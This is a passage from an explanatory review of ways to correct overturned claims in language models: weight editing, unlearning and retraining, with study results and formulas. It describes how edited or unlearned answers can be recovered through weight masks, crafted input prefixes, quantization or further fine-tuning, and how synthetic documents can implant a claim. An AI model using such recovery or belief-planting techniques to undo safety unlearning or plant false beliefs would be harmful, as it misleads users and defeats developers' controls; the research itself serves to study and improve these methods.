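| Facts that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | The target for a named patient in intensive care |
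| Other names for the subject | The sibling of Prince Roger Nelson | The target for critically ill adults |
| Other correct objects | Tyka Nelson is still a sibling | A target of 140 to 200 is still acceptable |
| Unrelated facts about the subject | Prince's mother is the same | The blood pressure target is the same |

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and an older method called MEND on models from 2019 to 2023. They counted only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only test questions that the model could answer beforehand. Average accuracy still ranged from 38% to 66%. When a question used another name for the subject, accuracy was at least 86.8% in every setting. Accuracy was much lower on questions about an edit's logical consequences, especially for well-known subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on these questions was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5%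 for popular ones. Tight glucose control was a widely discussed practice, so results for it may be closer to those for popular subjects.

Cohen and colleagues classified 200 failures of ROME on LLaMA, a 2023 model. The model gave the old answer in 20.5% of them. In 45% it avoided answering, using words such as "unknown", and in the other 34.5% it gave a different wrong answer or unrelated text. A tester who looked only for the old claim would miss about four-fifths of the failures.

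Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights. On LLaMA, it beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points. Larger models handled ripple effects better after a ROME edit, so current models might do better, but the largest model edited in this study had only 20 billion weights.

### Asking the question another way

A model can get even the edited fact wrong when the question is phrased differently. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine editing methods by adding "not" to the prompt. Suppose an edit changes an actress's native language from French to English. A model that has learned the fact should complete "Her native language is" with "English", but it should not complete "Her native language is not" the same way. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave the new answer with each kind of prompt after 2,000 edits.

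| Question set | AlphaEdit, "is" | AlphaEdit, "is not" | MEMIT, "is" | MEMIT, "is not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 98.2% | 69.4% |
| ZsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 96.7% | 60.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 77.5% | 6.2% |

Liu and colleagues argue that the edit merely ties the subject's name to the new answer, so the words in between hardly matter. They describe this as a complete collapse on all four sets, but the last row doesn't support that, because on Wiki-Counterfact the models rarely gave the new answer after "is not". Another of their tests did find a problem on that set. When they made the edit with a negated sentence ("is not English") and then asked the positive question, AlphaEdit's model still answered "English" or its equivalent 36.2% of the time.

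An unedited model might also make mistakes with "not", so the useful comparison is how often it does so with facts it learned in training. The true-or-false results are harder to explain away. Liu and colleagues showed edited models the new fact as a complete statement and asked whether it was true. Qwen2.5-7B, edited with MEMIT, gave the new answer to 93.4% of direct questions from Multi-CounterFact but judged only 37.3% of the same facts to be true. With AlphaEdit, the figures were 86.0% and 31.2%. After an edit like this, a model could recite the new glucose target when asked but reject a colleague's correct protocol as an error.

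Scoring methods can hide other failures. Many tests supply the correct beginning of an answer and check whether the model continues it, or cut the answer off before it can go wrong. Liu and colleagues report that when Yang and colleagues (2025) removed this help and let models write freely, some editing methods, though not all, performed far worse.

### Recovering the old answer

If an edit overwrote the old fact, nobody should be able to recover it without supplying it again. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested this by switching off a small share of the weights in an edited layer. For each combination of model and editing method, they looked for one set of weight positions, called a mask, that would undo many edits. They then applied the mask to edits of facts they had not used to choose it.

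The mask made the old answer more probable than the new one for 82% of these unseen ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, 79% in Llama-3.2-3B and 68% in Qwen2.5-7B. For MEMIT edits, the figures were 74%, 78% and 70%. Before masking, the old answer was more probable in at most 7.2% of cases. The mask contained no information about the facts it restored, so the edited models must still have contained them.

Holmov and colleagues think an edit works by producing an unusually strong signal in the edited layer. Attention in later layers then gives this signal so much weight that the original fact has little influence on the answer. When they kept the mask in place during new ROME edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%, which suggests that the edits need this mechanism. The evidence is clearest in GPT-2 XL, where the signal was 35 times its normal strength. In Llama-3.2, the signal was only modestly stronger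 at the edited layer, and the effect appeared mainly in later layers. The researchers did not test AlphaEdit.

In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) recovered old answers without changing the weights. They found input prefixes that restored the model's original top answer for 80% of unseen edited facts, averaged over three models and five editing methods, including AlphaEdit. Prefixes made of ordinary text restored 49%, but these matter more in practice because, once someone has found the text, anyone who can type a question could use it.

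The technique also improved recall in unedited models, so it may work partly by helping a model retrieve facts in general. The recovery rate therefore doesn't directly measure how much of the old fact each edit left behind, though this doesn't weaken the conclusion that the old facts survived.

Most of these edits therefore suppressed the old answer without removing it from the weights. Suppression might be good enough for a hospital whose staff ask ordinary questions, because both methods of recovering the old answer required a deliberate search. But both studies used CounterFact, whose edits replace a truth with a falsehood, so everything else the model has learned about the subject supports the old answer. For the blood sugar claim, the training text also includes years of writing that supports the new answer, which might make the old one harder to recover, but neither study tested a claim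 of that kind.

### A thousand edits in a row

Correcting a medical model would take many edits over time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that successive ROME and MEMIT edits steadily damaged neighboring facts, though more slowly with MEMIT. AlphaEdit did clearly better in tests by its developers, Fang and colleagues. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3, the new answer prevailed in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the score fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT.

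Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, looked for damage that such scores would miss. Anand made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B and then tested it on other facts, giving it documents that agreed or disagreed with its original answers. For each question and document, the study calculated:

M = log P(other answer) − log P(remembered answer)

When a document contradicts the model's memory, a large positive M means the model strongly favors the document, and a large negative M means it strongly favors its memory. A useful model has large margins where it is right and small ones where it is unsure, so software can pass the doubtful cases to a person.

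The mildest edits in the study used LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. They left the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, unchanged at 62.75%, but when the documents made false claims, the spread of the margins shrank by 36%. The error rate on the quarter of decisions in which the model was most confident also rose, from 21.7% to 34.2%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect of this kind. MEMIT, a locate-and-edit method, harmed these judgments about as much and lowered the MMLU score slightly, to 60.5%.

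Anand also tested a complete retrieval system in which every question came with a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after the gentle LoRA edits and to 45.4% after MEMIT. This was a stress test, and most real searches would return fewer contradictions. Still, a hospital that edits its model and also supplies it with documents could find that the edits make the model worse at using the documents.

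Some of the edited models were beyond use. Random guessing on MMLU scores 25%. Three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand counts fell to about that level after 1,000 edits with published settings:

| Model and method | MMLU after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B with AlphaEdit | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B with MEMIT | 24.3% |
| Mistral-7B with a more aggressive LoRA | 21.3% |

Throughout these runs, the usual test of whether the edits had worked gave a perfect score, so that test alone would not have revealed that the model was ruined.

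The AlphaEdit result conflicts with the good scores that Fang and colleagues reported after twice as many edits. The two studies used different models, and Anand estimated the statistics that protect existing knowledge from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have hurt both AlphaEdit and MEMIT. On Mistral, the harm from the gentle LoRA edits also depended on their order, varying more than threefold across three orderings of the same 1,000 facts.

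### Medical questions

Earlier tests of medical editing often used made-up facts as the new answers. *Editing Factual Knowledge and Explanatory Ability of Medical Large Language Models* (2024), for example, built part of its test by replacing entries in a medical database with false ones. In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead took real exam questions that a model had answered wrongly and edited in the right answers. Their test, MedEditBench, also checks whether the model can apply each new fact to a new clinical scenario and whether it still gives the answers it previously got right. The following results are for Llama-3.1-8B on one of the two exams, after single edits.

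| Method | Edited question correct | New scenario correct | Earlier right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 46.6% | 41.6% | 70.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.9% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| ROME | 32.7% | 29.6% | 61.6% |
| MEMIT | 28.3% | 25.2% | 64.8% |

The questions on this exam have four options, so guessing would get 25% right. Because Chen and colleagues chose questions that the model had got wrong, anything that made its answers more random would have raised its score from zero toward 25%. ROME's and MEMIT's results are therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything. AlphaEdit clearly did better on the edited question, but its advantage mostly disappeared in the new scenario, which is closer to what a doctor would ask.

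Chen and colleagues raised average scores by 6.3% to 11.3%, depending on the model, by editing in an explanation. They had the model write out the reasoning that led from a reference text to the right answer, then used that reasoning as the target of the edit. For blood sugar, the text could include the threshold and the exceptions that a triple leaves out, but they did not test a guideline that had changed.

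After 100 successive edits with MEMIT, Llama-3.1-8B scored zero on both general knowledge and school mathematics, and its output included random punctuation. After 100 edits with AlphaEdit, its mathematics score had fallen only from 77.9% to 76.5%. The MEMIT failure came after far fewer edits than the 10,000 that GPT-J withstood, but GPT-J received those in a single batch. Applying corrections in batches may therefore be safer than editing whenever a guideline changes.

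Even AlphaEdit made models worse at medicine, the subject a hospital cares about most. After 100 medical edits, accuracy on the medical parts of MMLU fell by 9.5 points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 28.3 points in Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama model's accuracy on other subjects fell by only 3.3 points. A general test of the model's abilities could easily miss a loss that is mainly in medicine.

### Replies from the methods' developers

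Meng and colleagues describe ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, not as a practical method of large-scale training, and they never recommended it for replacing overturned facts. This answers some of the criticism of ROME but not the criticism of MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which were introduced as ways to update models.

Much of the reported damage came from methods older than AlphaEdit, and Chen and colleagues' independent results support AlphaEdit on general abilities after 100 edits. Its projection protects other facts but does not make the model learn the new one more thoroughly. On three of Liu and colleagues' four question sets, Llama-3-8B edited with AlphaEdit still gave the new answer after "is not" more than half the time. Baser and colleagues also recovered old answers from models edited with AlphaEdit.

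Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, doubt that better formulas will solve the problem. A model's activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. They compare the size of an edit's effect in each direction with the normal signal there:

relative change = |change in that direction| / typical signal in that direction

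A change of 0.01 is trivial in a direction where the typical signal is 1, but it is ten times the typical signal in a direction where that signal is 0.001. Later layers may then pass the distortion on. Ren and colleagues don't assume that the weak directions carry important information, so their theory shows how a small edit could do widespread damage, not that every edit must. Their experiments are more persuasive for someone choosing a method, because a simple system that retrieved the new facts beat every method that changed the weights in every condition they tested.

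Some later developers have accepted this point and moved the edit outside the weights. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) describes LightEdit, a system that stores each new fact as text and uses a small model to decide whether it is relevant to the question. If it is, LightEdit adds the fact to the prompt and lowers the probability of the first word of the old answer. The table gives the average of the scores for direct questions, rephrased questions and unrelated facts after a long series of edits.

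| Method | ZsRE | CounterFact | RippleEdits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 3.6% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| MEMIT | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 62.2% | 63.0% | 58.4% |
| LightEdit | 96.6% | 93.0% | 98.2% |

LightEdit suppresses the old answer but leaves it in the weights, so anyone who runs the model without the added software gets the old answer back. It also has to identify which questions a correction applies to. For example, a lawyer asking about intensive care in 2005 should get the answer "80 to 110", and the model would be less likely to give it if LightEdit lowered the probability of "80".

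## Unlearning the old claim

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never learned certain material. It removes an old answer without necessarily supplying a new one, and researchers developed it for material that needs no replacement. European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased, authors object when a model recites their books, and safety researchers want models to lose knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. *LUNE* (2025), which presents one unlearning method, also mentions outdated information as something to forget, but few researchers have tested unlearning on outdated information.

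### A model that never saw the material

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) treats a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted examples as the gold standard. Retraining a large model for every request is too expensive, so unlearning methods train the existing model a little further and try to reach the same result. They usually need two sets of text, a forget set with the unwanted material and a retain set with knowledge the model should keep.

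That standard only partly suits a reversal. In the earlier example of 1,000 training documents, 100 gave the current glucose target of 140 to 180 mg/dL and the rest gave the old target of 80 to 110. A model trained on only those 100 would give the current target every time, but it might learn little about what doctors did in 2005. If the new guideline had appeared after the training text ended, removing the old documents would leave the model with no answer. Removing them would also discard whatever else they contained, such as sound advice on giving insulin.

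### Making the old answer less probable

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the forget set. If p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the text y after the prompt x, gradient ascent changes the weights to minimize:

forget loss = average of log p(y | x) over the forget set

The logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so this loss has no minimum, and training can keep damaging the model long after the old answer has disappeared. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent to remove a set of BBC news articles from a model. The model's score fell to zero both on those articles and on the ones it was supposed to retain.

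Most methods therefore add a retain term:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The number λ sets how much the retained text counts. In a version called gradient difference, the retain loss is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. Other versions penalize the model when its predictions on that set differ from the original model's.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the forget loss itself. It compares the model with the original, whose probabilities are p₀:

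NPO loss = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)])

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), and β controls how soon the training eases off. With β = 1, the push against a piece of text is 2r/(1 + r) times as strong as in gradient ascent, where r is p divided by p₀. At the start, r is 1 and the two are equally strong. Once the probability of the old glucose target has fallen from 90% to 9%, r is 0.1 and the push is 18% as strong. This slows the damage but doesn't always prevent it. In Wang and colleagues' test, NPO without a retain term also reduced both scores to zero.

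Di Gennaro and colleagues' method compares each word of the forgotten text with the model's most likely alternatives, and stops the training automatically once the original word no longer dominates in enough places. This limits exact repetition. If each of ten words has a probability of at most 50%, the model will produce all ten less than once in a thousand attempts. But the model can still state the claim in other words, such as "4.4 to 6.1 mmol/L".

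Other methods disrupt the model's internal activations instead of its answers. RMU, which researchers introduced in 2024 for hazardous knowledge, minimizes:

average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set

Here h(x) is the activations that a text x produces at a chosen layer, and h₀(x) is the same for the original model. The direction u is random, and c sets its length. Text on the forbidden subject then produces meaningless activations, and the later layers can't easily build a correct answer from them.

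### What replaces "80 to 110"

Di Gennaro and colleagues point out that the usual forget losses specify what should become less likely, but not what the model should do instead. Suppose a model gives the old glucose target 90% of the probability, the current target 9% and everything else 1%. If training cut the old target to 1% and kept the other answers in the same proportion to each other, the current target would rise to 89%. But the forget loss would be just as low if nearly all of the probability went to "8 to 11" or to a string of commas.

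No published study seems to have tried these methods on the glucose claim, so the last column below is a prediction based on the losses. The preference training row refers to DPO, which trains the model to prefer a chosen reply over the old one.

| Method | What training favors | Likely answer on the glucose target |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent alone | Anything except the old text | A wrong number or broken text |
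| Gradient difference, unrelated retain set | The same, plus normal answers on other subjects | Whichever range was next most probable |
| Gradient difference, current guideline in the retain set | The same, plus the guideline's wording | 140 to 180 |
| NPO alone | Less of the old text than in the original model | The next most probable range, or sometimes still 80 to 110 |
| Preference training toward "I don't know" | A refusal | "I don't know" |
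| RMU | Meaningless activations on the subject | Garbled or evasive text |

Only one of these methods reliably produces what a hospital needs, because its retain set supplies the new claim. Even then, the model may lose the history. The forget set would contain "The target is 80 to 110" and the retain set should contain "In 2005, the target was 80 to 110", so one part of the loss makes the same numbers less likely while the other makes them more likely. RMU has a similar difficulty, because a text that supports tight control and one that warns against it use mostly the same words.

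### TOFU, MUSE and newer tests

Two tests from 2024 shaped much of this research. In TOFU, researchers fine-tune a model on questions and answers about fictional authors, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. MUSE uses real text from BBC articles and the Harry Potter books. Testers check whether the unlearned model can recite the text or answer questions about it, whether it has kept the material it was meant to retain, and whether its behavior reveals that the text was in its training data. The last check matters for private records but not for the Leuven trial, since nobody needs to hide that a model was trained on it.

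Wang and colleagues report that in MUSE, the original model scored 63.9 out of 100 on questions about the news articles to be forgotten, while a model retrained without those articles still scored 33.1. Some answers can be guessed or learned from other sources, so the goal is not a score of zero, and a method that scores far below 33 has probably damaged the model.

Neither test measures whether the model gives a better answer afterwards. A fictional author has no corrected biography, so a model can do well on questions about the forgotten author by refusing or by giving a wrong name. Material about a fictional author is also easier to isolate than an overturned claim, which may appear in thousands of documents.

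*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that existing tests miss knowledge that resurfaces when someone rephrases a question or asks it indirectly. Those tests also contain too few questions about neighboring facts to detect when a model has forgotten too much. The paper's test, SUITE, covers both problems for real facts. The paper also argues that the retain set effectively defines what a model should forget. For the glucose claim, this would mean listing the ward targets, the cardiac surgery exception and the history in the retain set before training starts.

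Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, look inside the model instead. They estimate how much each internal connection contributes to the forgotten answers, before and after unlearning, and calculate:

divergence = sum of |contribution before − contribution after| / sum of |contribution before|

A value near zero means the connections are intact and the model has only learned to redirect their output. LUNAR, a method that redirects activations, scored 0.03 to 0.05. But a high value does not prove clean removal. One variant of NPO scored 1.43 but also reduced the model's MMLU score from 60.3% to 29.5%, close to guessing.

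### How rounding restores the old answer

Developers often compress a finished model by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. In its simplest form:

stored weight = Δ × round(w / Δ)

Δ is the rounding step. Suppose it is 0.1 and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.42 to 0.40. The computer stores 0.4 either way, so the change is lost. A move from 0.46 to 0.44 would be kept, because the stored value drops from 0.5 to 0.4. If weights are spread evenly between the steps, a change of 0.02 changes the stored value in one case out of five, but a change of 0.00003 does so in only one out of about 3,300.

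Changes that small are typical, because developers use gentle training and a retain term to protect the model's other knowledge. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured an average weight change of 0.00003 after gradient difference on a model with 7 billion weights. After 4-bit rounding, which allows 16 values per weight, more than 99.9% of the stored weights matched those in the original model. Their rounding step of 0.268 was unusually coarse. Sadhu and colleagues estimate a smallest step of about 0.00084 for a common 4-bit format, but the changes made by the methods they tested were still 47 to 828 times smaller than that.

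*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) brought this failure to attention. Sadhu and colleagues report its main result as that rounding to 4 bits recovered up to 83% of the forgotten knowledge. With 8 bits, the models behaved much as they did at full precision. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern on the news articles, where unlearned models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge at full precision and about 54% at 4 bits.

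### Remedies from 2026

Wang and colleagues round a small number of sensitive weights during unlearning, so that the model learns to forget despite the rounding. They also change only the layers that matter most for the material to be forgotten. The table compares their method with SURE, the remedy from the 2024 paper, which makes larger changes to selected parts of the model. All the unlearned models were trained using gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original.

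| Model | Knowledge of forgotten articles | Knowledge of retained articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 4-bit | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Retrained without the articles, 4-bit | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| Unlearned, full precision | 27.1 | 23.1 |
| Unlearned, 4-bit | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| Unlearned with SURE, 4-bit | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| Unlearned with Wang and colleagues' method, 4-bit | 33.0 | 38.9 |

Rounding undid most of the unlearning and most of the damage to retained knowledge. Both remedies kept the score on the forgotten material close to a retrained model's, but neither preserved knowledge of the retained articles as well as retraining did.

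Sadhu and colleagues' method, MANSU, finds the layers that contribute most to the answers the model should forget, freezes the weights there that matter most for retained text, and enlarges any remaining change too small to survive rounding. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 76.3% to 43.0%, and 4-bit rounding lowered it further, to 39.0%. The model's MMLU score fell by only three points, but its accuracy on questions about the biology it was supposed to retain dropped from 76.3% to 52.3%. A hospital would probably find that loss unacceptable, because its staff ask about facts close to the overturned claim.

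Rounding did less harm in these experiments than in the earlier ones. It restored five points on the same biology test after ordinary gradient ascent, and nothing after several other methods. The 83% therefore shows what can happen, but it isn't typical.

Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, choose layers by dividing the gradient strength of the forget loss by that of the retain loss. With a small Llama model, their method left a memorization score of 12.4 out of 100 at full precision, 20.4 at 8 bits and 24.4 at 4 bits. SURE combined with NPO scored 24.2 at 4 bits, so their method no longer had an advantage in forgetting. Even 8-bit rounding weakened most methods in their tests, contrary to the 2024 result. Ranjan and colleagues don't claim to guarantee erasure.

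### Further training can bring it back

Further training can also bring back unlearned material. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists research on "benign relearning", in which brief training on harmless text revives knowledge that seemed to be gone. Sadhu and colleagues warn that a little fine-tuning can easily undo unlearning in models that merely redirect their answers.

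A hospital could reverse the unlearning by accident if it made a model unlearn the old glucose target and later fine-tuned it on the hospital's own discharge letters, some of them from 2006. Even letters that don't state the target could strengthen the associations that once led the model to it. A check done before such training, or before quantization, is weak evidence about the version that staff will use.

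### Unlearning false and outdated claims

Only a handful of studies apply unlearning to claims that are false or out of date, and apparently none uses a medical reversal. Mishra and Mehreen's *QUAIL* is aimed at misinformation and at quantization together. Besides the forget and retain losses, it uses a penalty on outputs that remain too close to the original model's:

penalty = average of max(0, m/2 − |new score − original score|)

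The model turns the scores into word probabilities, and m is a margin set to 1. Requiring a large change in the output is meant to force weight changes large enough to survive rounding, but many tiny weight changes can add up to a large output change. If 10,000 weights each move by 0.0001 and their inputs are all 1, the output can move by 1, although rounding might erase nearly every weight change.

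The results are weak too. On the news articles at 4 bits, gradient difference left a knowledge score of 49.5, and *QUAIL* left scores between 47.4 and 53.1, depending on its settings. Mishra and Mehreen also tried to remove 1,690 tweets labeled as misinformation. The original model scored 16.2 for reproducing the tweets, where lower is better. After unlearning with *QUAIL*, it scored 17.5 at full precision and 16.4 at 4 bits. Mishra and Mehreen describe the method in their abstract as preserving forgetting, but it produced no measurable forgetting of the tweets.

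Fore, Singh and colleagues (2024) had clearer results in *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on false claims about climate change and then tried several ways to repair it. GPT-4 Turbo compared the model's answers with true claims and labeled each answer as matching, contradictory, or different but compatible.

| Model | Matches the true claim | Contradicts it |
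|---|---|---|
| Before the false claims | 60% | 6% |
| After the false claims | 31% | 42% |
| Gradient ascent on the false claims | 24% | 45% |
| Gradient difference on the false claims | 41% | 11% |
| Fine-tuning on true claims | 59% | 18% |
| Retrieval of true claims | 59% | 23% |

Of the repairs, gradient difference contradicted the truth least often, but nearly half of its answers neither matched nor contradicted the truth. Fine-tuning on true claims gave many more correct answers but somewhat more contradictions. The choice between them depends on whether a wrong answer does more harm than an unhelpful one.

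Fore and colleagues think unlearning worked because the model could "fall back" on what it had learned about the climate before they added the false claims. A model that learned the old claim about tight glucose control in its main training has no earlier, correct state to return to. But it may also have learned the correction, and suppressing the old claim could then bring the correction out.

The closest match to overturned knowledge comes from software, where libraries of ready-made code regularly replace old commands with new ones, but coding models keep suggesting the old ones. Liu, He and colleagues (*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, 2026) tested eight unlearning methods on such changes in eight Python libraries. They used only cases where the model had produced the old command in at least one of five attempts. The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder on code it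 had not seen during unlearning. The last column is the score on a general programming test.

| Method | Uses old command | Uses current command | General coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.9% | 20.0% | 51.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 2.0% | 4.0% | 42.7% |
| Gradient difference | 5.1% | 35.8% | 51.2% |
| NPO | 12.9% | 28.1% | 53.1% |
| Preference training toward "I don't know" | 10.2% | 28.6% | 47.0% |
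| Edit that names the replacement | 0.7% | 86.2% | 4.3% |

Gradient ascent removed the current command along with the old one. Gradient difference did much better, partly because its retain set consisted of the model's own completions that lacked the old command, and some of these used the current one. But in the other two models, gradient difference raised use of the current command by less than three points. Preference training toward "I don't know" also increased use of the current command, so it may not always produce the refusals predicted for the glucose question.

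Liu and colleagues prefer unlearning to the edit because a programmer can often complete the same code in several good ways. That argument is weaker for a glucose target, where only one or two ranges are acceptable and a model that avoids the old range could easily choose a worse one. A better reason to avoid the edit is that it destroyed nearly all of the model's coding ability.

It was considerably harder to make the models forget commands that became outdated after the models' training text ended. One possible reason is that the text contained little code using the replacements. If the same holds for medicine, unlearning would work best on old, well-known reversals and worst on recent changes to guidelines.

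Some methods combine removal with replacement. *Forgetting before Learning* (2023) removes the old knowledge and then trains in the new, while *CoME* (2025) removes outdated knowledge during an edit so that it doesn't interfere with the new. Combining the two suits an overturned claim better than removal alone.

### When removal is enough

Removing a claim without replacing it makes sense when the claim has lost its support and nothing has taken its place. The retracted *Lancet* paper on hydroxychloroquine and Covid-19 deaths is a good example, because a model should now behave almost exactly as if it had never seen the paper. "This analysis can't tell us whether the drug raised the risk of death" is a correct answer, whereas a similar reply about the glucose target would withhold advice that a patient needs.

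The forget set should then contain the paper's finding and the articles that repeat it as fact. The retain set should contain the retraction notice, the randomized trials of the drug in Covid-19 patients, and its established uses against malaria and lupus. Without this material, a model trained to avoid the finding might refuse to discuss the drug with a lupus patient who takes it.

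## Retraining the model on the current claim

When an overturned claim has a replacement, developers can train the model on the new claim so that it displaces the old answer. The options differ mainly in how much text they need, and the table lists them from least to most.

| Option | Training text | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | Dozens to thousands of items | The weights, or small matrices added to them (LoRA) |
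| Synthetic document finetuning | Thousands of generated documents about one claim | The same |
| Continued pretraining | Billions of words of new text, often mixed with old | Usually all the weights |
| Training afresh | The whole collection, filtered or dated | All the weights, from random starting values |

### Fine-tuning on questions and answers

A hospital that can't download a model's weights may still be able to pay the developer to fine-tune it. The hospital uploads questions with the answers it wants and gets access to its own altered copy. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested the fine-tuning services at OpenAI and Google.

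The medical part used 125 real changes to guidelines and treatment advice. For each model, the researchers chose 50 changes that it still got wrong and trained it on one question and answer per change, with up to 20 passes through the set. They then presented each change as a short clinical case. The table shows each model's best scores.

| Model | Trained question correct | Clinical case correct |
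|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16% | 16% |

In one example, the recommended age for routine vaccination of healthy adults against RSV, a respiratory virus, had risen from 60 to 75. After training, GPT-4o gave 75 when asked for the age, but when asked about a healthy 72-year-old woman, it recommended the vaccine because she was over 60.

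The full results don't include scores on the clinical cases from before training, so some of the correct answers may not be due to the training. Yes-or-no cases are also easy to guess.

The fine-tuned models' answers rarely changed when the date in a question did. After being trained on the temperature at a baseball game on September 8, 2024, one model gave the same temperature for that day in 2030. The three OpenAI models answered only 4% to 10% of such altered questions correctly. A model trained this way on the current glucose target might also give that target when asked about 2005.

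All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current services. The gap between reciting a change and applying it may also come from the training material, since each change appeared in only one question.

### The same updates in four formats

The format of the questions can affect how much a model learns from them. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and American cancer guidelines. The researchers asked the model whether each current recommendation was correct. When it rejected one, they recorded the answer it preferred and had it explain the difference. Another model then turned this material into training questions in four formats:

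- A short-answer question describes a patient and asks for the recommendation and the reasons for it.
- A multiple-select question offers options for one patient, and more than one may be right.
- A fill-in-the-blank question hides the updated term in a patient's description.
- An extended matching question describes several patients and offers one shared list of options.

An extended matching question on glucose could describe two intensive care patients, one at 125 mg/dL and one at 200, a patient on an ordinary ward, and a selected cardiac surgery patient. The options could include "no insulin yet", "start insulin and aim for 140 to 180" and "aim for 110 to 140". To answer correctly, the model has to distinguish the new rule from its exceptions and from related rules.

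The paper's test, SEER-Bench, contains 1,992 real cancer cases in which the model must work out the stage of the disease. HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' real conversations with AI models, measures whether the model keeps its other medical abilities. CARE is a retrieval method, and RECIPE is an editing method.

| Method | Stage correct | Stage and reasoning correct | HealthBench Professional |
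|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
| Extended matching | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |
| Short answer | 62.7% | 52.1% | 0.253 |
| Multiple select | 61.7% | 55.1% | 0.243 |
| Fill in the blank | 61.5% | 50.9% | 0.237 |
| Basic retrieval | 59.6% | 47.2% | 0.177 |
| CARE | 60.0% | 52.0% | 0.195 |
| RECIPE | 63.8% | 49.2% | 0.099 |
| AlphaEdit | 57.9% | 48.0% | 0.087 |

Even the weakest question format raised accuracy by 3.9 points, compared with 7.2 for extended matching. The format mattered more for the reasoning, which fill-in-the-blank training barely improved. Extended matching was also the best format for Llama-3.1-8B and for Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights.

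Retrieval and editing with AlphaEdit both lowered the HealthBench score, and editing cut it by more than half. The loss from retrieval must come from the text it added to the prompt, so switching retrieval off would restore the score. The damage from AlphaEdit is in the weights, and the edits produced almost no improvement in staging.

These results have limited relevance to overturned claims. The answers the model preferred did not have to match any earlier guideline, so some were probably ordinary errors. Going back to an earlier staging rule would change the answer in only about 50 of the test cases. Extended matching raised accuracy on these from 56% to 62%, a difference of three cases.

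Scores on an older test hint that the old answers weakened. Only 43.8% of its lung cancer questions have answers that still agree with current guidelines, and the score on them fell from 32.7% to 23.2% after extended matching. On its liver cancer questions, where 92.2% of the answers are still current, the score rose from 63.1% to 82.1%. But a model's score on outdated questions can also fall because it makes new mistakes. AlphaEdit's score on the lung cancer questions fell to 20.8%, although its model had learned little.

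All eight authors work for Xunfei Healthcare, a medical AI vendor in China, and they set up the rival methods themselves. They have released the test and their code, so others can check the comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 got 67.3% of the stages right without any extra training, which is relevant to a hospital that is free to change models.

### Synthetic document finetuning

In synthetic document finetuning, the model learns a claim from thousands of generated texts that take it for granted, much as it learned other facts in its original training. Slocum and colleagues produce the texts in four steps:

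1. Someone writes a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with background, reasons and consequences.
2. A language model lists kinds of documents that might mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and then specific ideas for each kind.
3. It writes the documents, which average about 500 tokens (words or parts of words).
4. It criticizes and revises each document once. A second revision brought no further gain.

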